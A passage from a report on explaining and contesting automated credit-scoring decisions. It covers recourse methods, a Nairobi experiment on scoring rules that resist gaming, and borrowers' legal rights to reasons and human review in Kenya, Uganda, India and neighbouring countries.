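Researchers now try to build models that leave refused applicants a way to qualify later, rather than searching for one after the refusal. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes several such methods, but finds a lack of work tailored to credit scoring that both equalises the effort applicants need and analyses credit risk and profit. Lenders would want to know the effect on profit before adopting any of these methods. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) deals with changes that cause further changes, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) deals with differences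 in what individuals can do. *RecourseBench* (2026) offers a common framework for evaluating the methods.

### When an explanation misleads

When two inputs measure the same thing, the main reason for a refusal can move down the list. Suppose the lender counts both unpaid loans and reminder messages, and the two counts are always equal. When it fits the model, the program may split the weight of 0.9 evenly between them. Each count then adds 0.36 to z, so the applicant's short history, which adds 0.5, moves to the top of the list even though her score is unchanged.

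Shapley values don't settle which of two correlated inputs explains a refusal, because there are two defensible ways to calculate them. If the software treats the inputs as independent, the number of reminders gets a value of zero when the model gives it no weight. If the software accounts for the correlation, the number of reminders can get a nonzero value, because it helps predict the number of unpaid loans. The practical solution is for the lender to group related inputs and state one reason for the group.

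The model may also change before the applicant returns. Suppose defaults rise and the lender refits its model, so that the constant in the formula goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The applicant follows the advice and returns after three months with a weekly inflow of Sh5,000 and slightly more history. The new model estimates her chance of default at 26 percent, and the lender refuses her again. If she had cleared the unpaid loan instead and her inflow had stayed at Sh3,000, the estimate would have been 21 percent and the lender would have approved her.

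Lenders that retrain their models monthly, as one large Nairobi bank does for existing customers, will regularly find that a new model has made their earlier advice to applicants out of date. A lender could advise changes that would put the applicant well above the cut-off, but she would then have to do more than strictly necessary. It could instead honour its advice for a fixed period, which puts the burden on the lender. Researchers call advice that survives a new model "robust recourse". In November 2026, the date of *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), they were still working on who should bear the burden of keeping it valid.

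A dishonest lender could use explanations to hide its real reasons for refusing a loan. If it marks down people with cheap handsets, for example, it could fit a second, simpler model to its own decisions, using only history, inflow and unpaid loans, and take the stated reasons from that model. People with cheap handsets tend to have small inflows, so the second model would reproduce many of the decisions, and "low weekly inflow" would look like an honest reason.

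Software that explains a model by feeding it artificial applicants has a different weakness, because a lender could program the model to recognise such applicants and score them by a harmless rule. No borrower could detect either trick from her own notice. To find them, an auditor would need the actual model and a record of its decisions. Mutiso wants lenders to require their software suppliers to provide an audit log that a third party can read.

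### Secrecy and gaming

Many lenders object to explaining their rules because borrowers could then cheat, and this concern has some basis. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. But he worked out the lender's rule even though it had been kept secret.

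Ordinary customers guess at the rule too. In 2014 CGAP, a research organisation that works on financial inclusion, interviewed M-Shwari users in Kenya and M-Pawa users in Tanzania. CGAP's *Digital Credit* describes M-Shwari customers who borrowed, repaid and immediately borrowed again because they believed this would raise their limits. It may have worked, but honest borrowers who guess wrong can pay for loans that do nothing to raise their limits. At M-Shwari's fee of 7.5 percent, four unneeded loans of Sh1,000 cost Sh300.

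The case for secrecy is also much stronger for some inputs than for others. If a borrower pays off an old loan because the lender named it as the reason for refusal, the lender loses nothing and the earlier creditor is repaid. If she passes the same Sh2,000 back and forth with her sister to make her inflows look larger, the inflated figure misleads the lender. The age of her account is hard to fake, but telling her about it does little for her except discourage her from changing her phone number.

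### An experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how much worse a decision rule performs when it is disclosed, and whether a better-designed rule can reduce that loss. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built an app that recorded how people used their phones, including the timing of calls and texts and the use of apps, battery and wifi. They turned these records into more than 1,000 inputs. They recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and could travel to the centre. The study ran in weekly rounds in 2019 and January 2020, and participants were paid by mobile money each Wednesday.

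Every week the app offered participants a "challenge". In control weeks they got a fixed bonus without having to change their behaviour. In "simple" weeks the app paid for one behaviour, for example Sh12 for every incoming call, up to Sh250. The researchers varied the behaviour and the amount at random, and used the results to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change.

Their model assumes that faking gets steadily harder the further a person moves from her usual behaviour. Someone who normally does x of something, and receives a reward of β for each additional one, will move to

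x + β / c

where c is the cost of changing that behaviour. The estimates of c were about 0.035 for a text sent and 0.48 for an outgoing call, in US cents (a shilling was worth about one cent). A reward of half a cent for each would therefore bring about 14 extra texts a week but only one extra call. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much talk time varies, were harder than simple averages.

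People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. This variation is the main difficulty for a lender, because it makes skilled fakers hard to tell from good customers. If everyone exaggerated equally, the lender could subtract the exaggeration.

A standard method chooses the constant α and the weights β to make the first of these expressions as small as possible on average, where y is the correct decision for each person:

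(y − α − βx)²

The researchers' adjusted method, which they call "strategy-robust", makes the second one as small as possible:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The adjusted method differs only in using the behaviour people will show once the rule is in force, instead of their behaviour before they had a reason to change it. In practice, it gives less weight to inputs that people can easily fake. The standard rule for guessing who had a high income counted incoming texts in a person's favour. The adjusted rule ignored them and reduced the penalty for each outgoing text from about 0.4 to 0.1 cents.

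In the final weeks, the researchers tested standard and adjusted rules with "complex" challenges. A typical one offered up to Sh1,000 if the app predicted from the participant's phone use that she was a high earner. Others concerned intelligence, marital status, skill with technology, number of friends and phone activity. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one kind of rule, and told them either only the goal or the rule as well. Those who saw the rule got the payment formula in words and an on-screen calculator that showed what they would earn.

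Participants who knew only the goal often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Across all the challenges, an estimated 38.5 percent of their changes were in the direction that paid more, compared with 75.4 percent among those who saw the rule. The table below shows the typical payment error, which is the difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid based on the person's true characteristics.

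| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made the error 23 percent larger than when the rule was secret. Disclosing the adjusted rule instead made it only 9.3 percent larger, so the adjustment removed 59 percent of the increase. These figures are imprecise. The 9.3 percent has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percent. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the loss of accuracy from disclosure at about 8 percent.

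### How far this applies to loans

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app did not predict who would repay. It also predicted its actual targets poorly, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income. The researchers attributed this to a small, fairly uniform group observed for a short time. They also chose challenges partly because the two methods produced different rules for them. As Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in their online appendix, this tends to pick rules that are more sensitive to gaming than usual, so both the damage from disclosure and the benefit of the adjustment may be smaller elsewhere.

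The incentives also differ, because participants kept what they earned while borrowers have to repay. Getting a loan by faking is worth much less than a reward of the same size to someone who intends to repay, but it is worth the whole amount to someone who does not. The average Kenyan digital loan in December 2025 was 16 times the largest weekly reward in the experiment. Disclosure in lending would therefore attract the customers a lender most wants to avoid, who had no equivalent in the experiment.

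However, the researchers disclosed far more than any refused borrower would learn. Their participants saw every weight in the rule and could calculate the payoff from each extra call. A notice that lists an unpaid loan and a short history reveals neither the weights nor the cut-off. Giving each refused person two or three reasons should therefore harm the lender much less than publishing the whole formula. A fraud ring could collect many such notices and piece the rule together, as the man with 30 SIM cards did without any notices, but a lender can look for rings in other ways.

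Lenders might reply that they can keep their rules secret and retrain often, as is usual in the industry. The researchers simulated this with their Kenyan data. Retraining did nearly as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence. Frequent retraining also makes advice to refused borrowers expire sooner.

The adjusted method requires measuring how easily people can change each behaviour. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people to guess. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measurements, but in simulations a rule built on them did substantially better than the standard rule for income and about the same for intelligence.

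The experiment weakens the claim that a lender has to choose between an accurate score and one it can explain. It doesn't show how much more default a lender should expect, because a payment error of a few dollars can't be converted into a number of unpaid loans. Measuring that would require disclosing the rule to some loan applicants and not others, and comparing how the two groups repay.

### What borrowers understand

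A correct and specific reason doesn't help a borrower who can't follow it. In focus groups for the Nairobi experiment, people had trouble with decimals and complicated sums, so Björkegren and colleagues rounded the weights and wrote "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 per message. They limited each rule to three inputs, partly to make it easy to follow and fit it on a small screen. They also left out some inputs they found hard to describe, including measures of how much a behaviour varies. Measures of variation were among the hardest to fake, so a lender may have to choose between an input that is hard to fake and one it can explain.

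The change in participants' behaviour suggests that many of them understood a simple rule when they had a calculator to try it out. But they all owned smartphones and had attended a session at the centre with staff on hand to help, so the finding may not apply to a farmer who gets a one-line refusal on a basic phone.

*Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) distinguishes explanations that educate an applicant from those that help her get a loan later. A related paper, *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), reports that people found specific factors related to credit, jobs, income and debt understandable and therefore acceptable, such as an unstable job or a limited credit history. These factors are familiar from bank lending. A lender that uses phone data could give a similar explanation to an applicant with an unpaid loan, but it is hard to see what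 it could write to one refused because she calls too few people.

No published test seems to cover whether refused borrowers in East Africa or South Asia understand the reasons they receive. The nearest evidence is about loan terms, and comes from a digital loan in Malawi that cost 10 percent for 15 days. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson found that most borrowers did not know those terms. Short phone lessons, given to randomly chosen borrowers, improved their knowledge but did not lead them to repay on time more often. The lessons also slightly increased demand for loans, so more of these borrowers eventually defaulted. They were learning about a product they could already get, whereas someone who learns that a false record led to her refusal can get the record corrected, but only if the lender or the credit bureau accepts her proof.

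## Rights to reasons and human review in East Africa

In Kenya, a refused applicant can turn to two bodies of law. Data protection law binds anyone who uses personal data, including banks, phone companies, scoring firms and app lenders. The central bank (CBK) writes rules that deal with loans directly, but they bind only lenders that take no deposits.

### Section 35 of the Data Protection Act

The central provision is section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019; current text at Kenya Law), which took effect in November 2019. It gives every person a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for her or significantly affects her. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, if a law authorises the decision and protects her interests, or if she consented.

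The rest of the section requires a company that has made such a decision to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that software alone made it. The person may then ask the company to reconsider or to make a new decision that isn't based solely on automated processing. Within a reasonable time, the company must consider the request and any relevant information the person has sent, comply with the request, and write back with the steps it took and the outcome.

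A refused applicant should consider whether to ask the lender to reconsider its decision or to make a new one. Section 35 does not require a person to be involved in reconsidering, so the lender could run the same data through the same model and report the same result. A person must take part in a new decision. The lender must carry out whichever review she requests, but it can still refuse her the loan.

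The notice only has to tell the borrower that the decision was automated, not why it went against her. None of the steps has a deadline in days. The section lets her make her request "after a reasonable period" from the notice, which, read literally, would make her wait before objecting. This is probably a drafting slip, since the wording closely follows section 14 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which gave people one month to ask.

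The Act does not define "significantly affects", and a lender might argue that refusing someone Sh500 doesn't qualify. Kenya's data protection regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, reads the phrase more broadly. Its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) lists credit among the decisions that significantly affect people, with no minimum amount, and treats loan limits and terms, as well as refusals, as part of the problem. On that reading, a borrower who asks for Sh10,000 and is offered Sh1,000 can also use section 35. The note is the regulator's interpretation of the Act, and a court could disagree.

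### Whether the exceptions empty the right

Loan apps' routine requests for consent may not be enough for lenders to use the consent exception. The Act defines consent as express, free, specific and informed. Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), which fill in the details of the Act, add that consent is not free if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms, if the person can't refuse without detriment, or if the company bundles several purposes together. A lender that relies on consent must also tell the applicant beforehand that it will use her data for automated decisions.

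A typical app fails several of these tests. The applicant must accept everything with a single tap or get no loan. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner concludes that consent is unsuitable when it is a condition of getting a service.

The contract exception is more serious. A lender does have to automate the first decision, because nobody could decide millions of small loans by hand within minutes, and the fee on an average loan doesn't pay for a loan officer. But that doesn't mean the lender must refuse to look again when an applicant asks, and most refused applicants probably never ask.

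The regulator's guidance accepts contract as a lawful ground for using an applicant's financial data to assess her application, but only where the processing is necessary rather than convenient. Having a lawful ground under section 30 doesn't by itself allow a lender to decide by software alone under section 35, and the guidance doesn't discuss when the section 35 exceptions apply. One passage tells companies to make sure that software alone does not make significant decisions. Yet the guidance's example of a compliant digital lender, an invented firm called Jua Kali Credit, scores applicants automatically and tells them that they can ask for human review of an adverse decision. The example is the better guide to what the regulator expects, since a flat ban on significant decisions by software alone would make most phone lending in Kenya unlawful.

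On the most natural reading of the Act, a lender that qualifies for the contract exception must still follow the notice and review procedure, because the exceptions apply only to subsection (1), which contains the right itself. The procedure is in subsections (3) and (4), which apply whenever a company "takes a decision" of this kind.

A lender could argue that the procedure applies only where the right does, because it exists only to serve that right. The duty to notify people would then cover only decisions that the Act already forbids, which would be an odd result. The British model also counts against this reading, because section 14 of the UK Act imposed its procedure specifically on decisions within one of the exceptions, those authorised by law. Kenya's General Regulations also list a lender's duties on automated decisions without any exception for contract or consent.

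The exceptions probably mean that a borrower cannot insist on a human decision from the start but can still ask for one afterwards. For a loan of a few thousand shillings, she is more likely to use the right to ask afterwards.

### A clerk who approves every refusal

A lender could try to avoid section 35 by having an employee sign off on each refusal. Whether this works depends on how much human involvement is needed for a decision to no longer count as "solely automated", and Kenya's legal texts differ on this.

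| Text | What counts as automated | Does a token sign-off avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data Protection Act, section 35 | A decision "based solely on automated processing" | Unclear |
| General Regulations, regulation 22 | A decision "without any human involvement" | Yes, if read literally |
| Regulator's 2026 guidance | A decision with no "meaningful human involvement" | No |

The lender's best argument rests on the definition in regulation 22, since an employee who clears 500 refusals an hour, spending about seven seconds on each, still provides some human involvement. But that definition applies only "in this regulation". It can narrow the duties in regulation 22, such as the duty to explain the logic of the decision, without changing what section 35 means. A lender relying on such brief review would therefore be taking a risk, although no wording in the Act itself rules the practice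 out.

Under the regulator's guidance, a real reviewer needs authority to reverse the decision, competence, and the information to judge it. In an example about an insurer, the reviewer has to examine the claim afresh. An inspector could check whether a lender's reviewers meet these requirements. If they approved 10,000 refusals in a row without changing one, or never saw more than the score, their sign-off would be hard to defend as real review.

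Lenders' staff also choose the features, set the cut-off and retrain the models. They do this without considering the individual applicant, so it should not count as human involvement in the decision, although a lender might argue that it does. If it did count, no decision by software would be solely automated, because people write all software.

### When the score comes from another company

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union help to interpret these provisions, though they don't bind Kenyan courts. They are relevant because section 35 starts with nearly the same words as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Kenya's regulations borrow the European phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

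In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank usually wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

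Kenyan lending has the same gap. Mwesigwa and colleagues found that the credit bureau's data make up most of an applicant's final score at one large Nairobi bank. If a Kenyan court followed *SCHUFA*, the bureau might itself have to notify refused applicants and respond to them. The same reasoning could apply to a phone company that scores its customers for a partner bank. An M-Shwari customer could then question Safaricom as well as NCBA, which would help if NCBA could tell her only the score.

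The ruling also makes it harder for lenders to rely on a token human sign-off, because the Court looked at what the score did in practice and gave little weight to whose name was on the refusal. It did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". A lender that refuses half the people with a given score, after looking at their payslips, would have a good case that it makes its own decisions.

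### What the lender has to explain

Regulation 22 requires a lender that uses automated decisions to tell people so, give them meaningful information about the logic, explain the likely consequences, and let them obtain human intervention and express their point of view. "Logic" could mean a general account of how the model works, the same for every customer, or the reasons for one refusal. The regulator's guidance leans towards individual reasons, since it requires credit scorers to explain the main factors in an adverse score, though only when the applicant asks.

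*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with the same phrase in European law. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

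That is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the invented applicant that Sh5,000 a week would have led to approval. Under the Court's standard, the lender would not have to disclose its weights, and sending her the weights alone would not be enough. The Court also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. Kenya's Act lets the Data Commissioner demand explanations and information from any company the Act covers, so the office could do the same.

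A refused applicant can also ask for her data without waiting for reasons. Under the General Regulations, a company must answer an access request within seven days, free of charge. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner counts scores and other inferences about a person as her personal data, and its guidance extends the right of access to the inputs, the outputs and the scores. The right of access may be the most useful right for someone who suspects a wrong input, because it does not depend on the definition of an automated decision.

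The applicant whose lender counted a repaid loan as unpaid, because its software missed the confirmation message, might ask for her data on the day she is refused and receive it a week later. If the lender accepts her proof, it has 14 days to correct the entry. She can then request a new decision, which has no fixed deadline. If the lender takes the full 14 days, at least three weeks pass before anyone reconsiders her application. That is too late for school fees due on Friday, but the correction still helps with her next loan and every later decision that would have used the false entry.

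Regulation 22 also covers the decision itself, requiring lenders to process data in a way that "eliminates discriminatory effects and bias". Borrowers can cite this standard when they object to an unfair rule rather than a false record. No lender could fully eliminate bias, since any score will work somewhat worse for some group, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much difference is too much. The guidance requires regular bias audits of credit scores, which could supply the evidence a single borrower lacks, but it doesn't require lenders to publish the results.

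### Checks before the first application

Before scoring anyone, a lender must also carry out an impact assessment under section 31 of the Act if its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out the safeguards. The lender must submit the report sixty days before processing begins, and if the assessment shows a high risk, it must also consult the Data Commissioner before starting.

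The guidance clearly requires an assessment for credit scoring for loans. It also says companies should test their human review procedure before launch and check that the system can produce explanations people understand. The lender must review the assessment before any material change, and the guidance mentions model retraining as a change to manage this way. A bank that updates its models every month could hardly file a new assessment sixty days before each update, so whether it can comply depends largely on which updates count as material.

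Section 31 does not require the lender to publish the assessment, so an applicant never sees it, but it can still help her indirectly. If a lender told the regulator in the assessment that trained staff would review disputed refusals, and she got only a call-centre agent reading out the score, the regulator could compare that written promise with what happened.

Limits on phone data also date from this early stage. Kenya Law's *The Central Bank of Kenya (Digital Credit Providers) Regulations* (2022) allowed lenders to collect only information reasonably required to assess, approve, pay out and collect a loan. The limit was loose, because a lender can claim that any data that predicts repayment is required for the assessment. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2023) described lenders gathering call and text logs, photos and Facebook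 contacts from people who often didn't know what they had agreed to. Its chapter on borrowers' rights covers access, objection, correction and deletion, among others, but has no heading on automated decisions.

The 2026 guidance is stricter about data. It gives the example of a lender that feeds contact lists and social media activity into a credit model, and treats this as a breach of the rule that companies collect only what they need. It says the lender should use only relevant financial and transaction data. But elsewhere it describes a lender that scores people on "social metadata" and goes through that lender's duties without objecting to the data. Jua Kali Credit, the compliant lender, uses "device usage patterns". A Kenyan lender could reasonably conclude that it may not copy an address book, but still not know whether it may count how many people an applicant calls.

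### Reasons for refusal in lending rules

Data protection law makes the applicant ask for reasons, but draft rules from the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) required non-deposit-taking credit providers to tell rejected applicants immediately and state the reasons. This duty applied whether software or a person made the decision, so a token human sign-off would not have removed it.

This would have been new, because the part of the 2022 regulations that governs lending contains no duty to explain a refusal. The regulations did require lenders to take reasonable steps to assess whether a customer could repay, and to resolve customers' complaints within thirty days. But they defined a "customer" as a person who obtains credit, so on a literal reading a lender did not have to run a complaints channel for someone refused on her first application. The 2025 draft added a wider term, "consumer", which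 includes people who seek a loan.

The draft also did not define "reasons", so a lender might give only "low score". It required reasons when a lender denied a loan application, but it is unclear whether offering a tenth of the requested amount counts as a denial. It did not require reasons when a lender cut an existing customer's limit. Both the 2022 regulations and the draft let lenders set the criteria for limits in their own credit policies, which go to CBK with the licence application rather than to borrowers.

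The draft would also have barred lenders from outsourcing the decision to grant loans, another rule missing from the 2022 provisions on lending. The rule was probably aimed at firms that rent a licensed lender's name, but it could affect scoring too. A lender that buys a score and applies its own cut-off would say that it still makes the decision. A lender that approves whatever the scoring firm recommends would find that harder to argue, for much the same reasons as in *SCHUFA*. The draft let lenders outsource other work if the contracts gave CBK access to the outside firms' records and systems, so CBK could have inspected a scoring company's model directly.

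The Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) has since replaced the 2022 regulations. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), issued in May, describes the final version as eleven parts, including credit appraisal (Part IV), consumer protection (Part V) and an enforceable code of conduct (Part VIII). It also states that the 2022 regulations lapse once the new ones are published. Business Daily reported on 3 October 2026 that CBK had just published them.

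Neither the impact statement nor Business Daily's report settles whether the final rules kept the duty to give reasons and the outsourcing bar. The impact statement mentions credit appraisal only as a subject heading. Business Daily's report shows that CBK changed the draft, since the final rules add a Sh1 million fine for paying annual fees late. Until a borrower or her adviser has checked the published regulations, the 2025 wording is only a guide to what CBK wanted.

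The impact statement's cost analysis discusses banks that break the Banking Act, which the new regulations don't cover, and concludes that the rules will not affect the public. CBK seems to have carried this passage over from a different set of rules. The analysis does not weigh the cost of giving reasons against the benefit or include lenders' estimates of that cost, although software that already ranks an applicant's data could produce a standard reason at almost no cost per refusal.

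### Borrowers outside the lending rules

Both the 2022 regulations and the 2025 draft exclude banks, microfinance banks, licensed savings cooperatives and the Post Office Savings Bank. A person refused by an app lender might therefore be entitled to immediate reasons, while a person refused an M-Shwari loan, a Fuliza overdraft or a KCB mobile loan would not be, at least under these rules. This difference could apply even if both had the same kind of phone, the same M-Pesa records and the same complaint.

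Section 35 closes part of this gap because the Data Protection Act also covers banks and companies based abroad that process the data of people in Kenya. For these borrowers, Section 35 is the main legal route to a human review, though there is uncertainty about its notice periods and exceptions.

CBK's draft consumer protection framework of March 2026 could close more of the gap. According to Global Law Experts, a legal website that treats the framework as already in force, lenders must check affordability before approving any credit, document the applicant's income and expenses, keep records of credit decisions for a set period, and run an internal complaints procedure. If the final version covers banks, the record-keeping duty would be the most useful for contesting a decision, because it would preserve the data for a reviewer.

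An affordability check can also work against applicants. A vegetable seller with no payslip may fail an income-and-expense test that she would have passed on her phone records. But "your expenses are too high for this loan" is a reason she can understand and answer with evidence, and a score alone doesn't give her one.

### Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda and Ethiopia

Uganda passed a data protection law in 2019, Rwanda in 2021, Tanzania in 2022 and Ethiopia in 2024. Rwanda's law, like Kenya's, follows the European pattern of a right against solely automated decisions, with exceptions.

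Uganda's law seems to offer a refused applicant much less than Kenya's. It follows an older model in which a person can object to automated decisions by writing to the company, which must then notify her and reconsider. But the provision appears to exclude decisions made while a company is considering whether to enter into a contract with her, and these include loan refusals. Kenya's contract exception at least requires the lender to show that the decision was necessary, and probably leaves the review procedure in place, while Uganda's exclusion seems to remove the procedure as well. If NCBA refuses a customer a MoKash loan in Uganda, she may therefore have weaker rights than a customer it refuses an M-Shwari loan in Kenya on similar data.

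### The lenders' own proposal

Kenya's lenders don't reject these rights outright. In an allAfrica article of September 2026, Mutiso supports plain-language reasons, human review and a way to correct wrong data. He wants lighter duties for simple scorecards than for complex AI models.

He has a point, because a simple scorecard is easier to explain, and a lender using one could reasonably skip much of the testing a random forest needs. Lighter rules might even encourage lenders to choose models people can understand.

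A simple model can wrong an applicant as badly as a complex one. The invented lender uses a formula with only three inputs, yet it refuses a woman who has repaid her loan because one input is false. She needs notice, access to the data, correction and a reviewer, which a simpler formula would not provide. An exemption for simple models would also cover much of the market, if the short lists of inputs that Mwesigwa's interviewees preferred are typical, and lenders would have an incentive to describe their models as simple. The Data Protection Act does not distinguish simple models from complex ones, and the regulator's definition of AI is wide enough to include a scorecard.

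A narrower concession would keep the borrower's rights the same for every model and reduce only the technical work, such as how often a lender must commission an outside audit. The 2026 guidance is already a step in this direction, recommending governance in proportion to the system's scale and risk.

Mutiso also cites Europe in support of his case, but he is wrong that duties for credit scoring began there in August 2026. The EU's AI Act treats the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and those duties were originally due to start then, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month. European lenders already have to explain automated refusals, however, because *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rest on data protection law that has applied since 2018. Kenya has had a comparable law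 since 2019, so its lenders don't need to wait for an AI statute before telling applicants why they were refused.

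## Rights of borrowers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka

India has no equivalent of section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, and Pakistan's parliament had not passed a data protection law by late 2025. Both countries protect people who borrow by phone mainly through conduct rules, which tell lenders how to treat every customer. These rules protect even borrowers who have never heard of them, but they are less useful to a borrower who complains that the lender got her case wrong. Sri Lanka has passed a law giving people the right to have automated decisions reviewed, but has postponed the start of that right.

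### India's digital lending rules

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, issued the *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025* on 8 May 2025. Six months later it reorganised its rulebook into 244 sets of directions, according to SCC Online's *RBI's Comprehensive Framework of 244 Directions* (2025). Most sets now each cover a single type of institution. The rules for non-bank finance companies, the usual lenders behind Indian loan apps, are in the RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions* (2025), last updated in April 2026.

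These rules bar loan apps from accessing an applicant's files and media, contact list, call logs and telephony functions, even with her consent. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, with her explicit consent, but only to sign her up and check her identity. A lender therefore can't use her movements to assess her credit.

Text messages, the data that Nairobi's scoring firms value most, aren't on the RBI's list of phone data that lenders may not access. The list ends in "etc.", so the RBI could argue that it covers them. A lender could reply that the RBI would have named something so widely used if it had meant to ban it. Even if the lender is right, it may collect messages only if it needs them and has the applicant's prior, explicit consent on record.

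Because of the ban, lenders may now refuse some applicants with no credit history who would have qualified on their call patterns. Agarwal and colleagues found that detailed call patterns were the most useful phone data for predicting default at a large Indian lender. However, the data lenders can still use, such as bank records, are easier for applicants to check.

The applicant can refuse consent for particular data, limit sharing with third parties, withdraw consent later and have the lender delete her data. But the rules don't stop a lender from refusing her a loan if she withholds consent, so she has little real choice over data the lender considers essential.

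### Finding the lender behind the app

The RBI uses the term "lending service provider" for the technology firms that own many Indian loan apps. Some providers also help to assess applicants, but the finance company remains fully responsible for their work. It can't answer a complaint by saying that another firm calculated the score, whereas before *SCHUFA* the German credit bureau and bank could each say the other was responsible. The provider may store only basic details such as the applicant's name and address, so borrowers can also ask the finance company about the data behind a refusal.

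Finance companies must name their apps and providers on their websites and report every app to the RBI, which publishes the list without verifying the entries. An applicant can use the list to find out which company claims an app, but not as proof that the company behaves well.

Apps that pass each application to several lenders must show all matching offers and name the lenders that did not match, so a refused applicant at least learns who turned her down. They must also treat similarly placed borrowers consistently and document their matching method. These rules are the closest the digital lending chapter comes to regulating an algorithm, but they cover how the app matches people with lenders rather than how each lender scores them.

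### Offers, limits and complaints

An applicant who gets an offer has more protection than one who is refused. The lender must give her a key facts statement, a standard summary of the loan in a language she understands. It must include the annual percentage rate, which combines interest and fees. RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Responsible Business Conduct) Directions* (2025) gives the example of a two-year loan of ₹20,000 at 15 percent interest with ₹400 in fees, which has an annual percentage rate of 17.07 percent. The offer stays open for at least three working days, or one working day if the loan runs for less than a week, so someone offered too little can use that time to look elsewhere.

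She also has a cooling-off period of at least one day after taking the loan. If she cancels in that time, she repays the principal and a proportionate share of the annual cost, without a penalty. For the ₹20,000 loan, one day costs about ₹9. The lender may also keep a reasonable processing fee if the key facts statement disclosed it.

In India, lenders can raise a credit limit only if the borrower asks, and they must evaluate her request and keep it on record. In Kenya, limits usually rise without a request as customers repay. The Indian rule aims to prevent unwanted debt, but it also creates a record that a borrower can cite if her limit stays low. The chapter has no matching rule on cutting limits.

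The lender and any provider that deals with borrowers must each appoint a grievance officer to handle complaints and display that person's contact details in the app. If the lender rejects a complaint, gives an unsatisfactory reply or doesn't reply within 30 days, the borrower can take it to the RBI's ombudsman.

The text suggests that a refused applicant can complain as a "borrower", because it also uses that word for people who don't yet have a loan, for example when it requires lenders to assess "the borrower's creditworthiness" before lending. A lender might still argue that refused applicants aren't borrowers. That argument was stronger under Kenya's 2022 lending regulations, which defined a customer as someone who had obtained credit.

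### Which lenders must give reasons

Indian banks had to explain loan refusals long before loan apps existed, and the RBI extended the duty to loans of every size in 2007. Its current rules for small finance banks, which it licenses to serve small customers, require the bank to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a credit card application or a loan of any type or amount. The bank must give the reasons within the time limit for credit decisions, which it sets and publishes itself.

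Larger banks almost certainly have the same duty. The October 2025 draft of the *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Directions* (2025) included it in nearly identical words, and the final version for small finance banks kept it. The RBI issued the final directions for commercial banks on 28 November 2025, according to TaxGuru's *RBI (Commercial Banks*, and updated them in October 2026.

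India's fair practices code for finance companies requires them to acknowledge every application and disclose why they charge different categories of borrowers different interest rates. They should preferably also say how long the decision will take. But they don't have to tell applicants why they were refused, so whether someone gets an explanation can depend on whether a bank or a finance company is behind the app. Finance companies make many of the small app loans where an explanation would help most. If a refusal is based on a credit bureau report, India's separate credit bureau law also applies.

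The wording for banks is also loose, with no requirement for how specific the reasons must be. The bank states the reasons that "in the opinion of" the bank led to the rejection, so it could write "internal score below threshold" and argue that it had complied. The words "after due consideration" in the same sentence help the applicant a little, because they imply that the bank considered her case rather than just passing on a number. As in Kenya's 2025 draft, offering a smaller loan than she asked for probably doesn't count as a rejection.

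The codes also differ on discrimination. Small finance banks may not discriminate in lending on grounds of sex, caste or religion, while the code for finance companies mentions only disability. A borrower who suspects that a small finance bank's score works against women can cite the code, but with a finance company she would have to look for a standard elsewhere.

### A review from before the software

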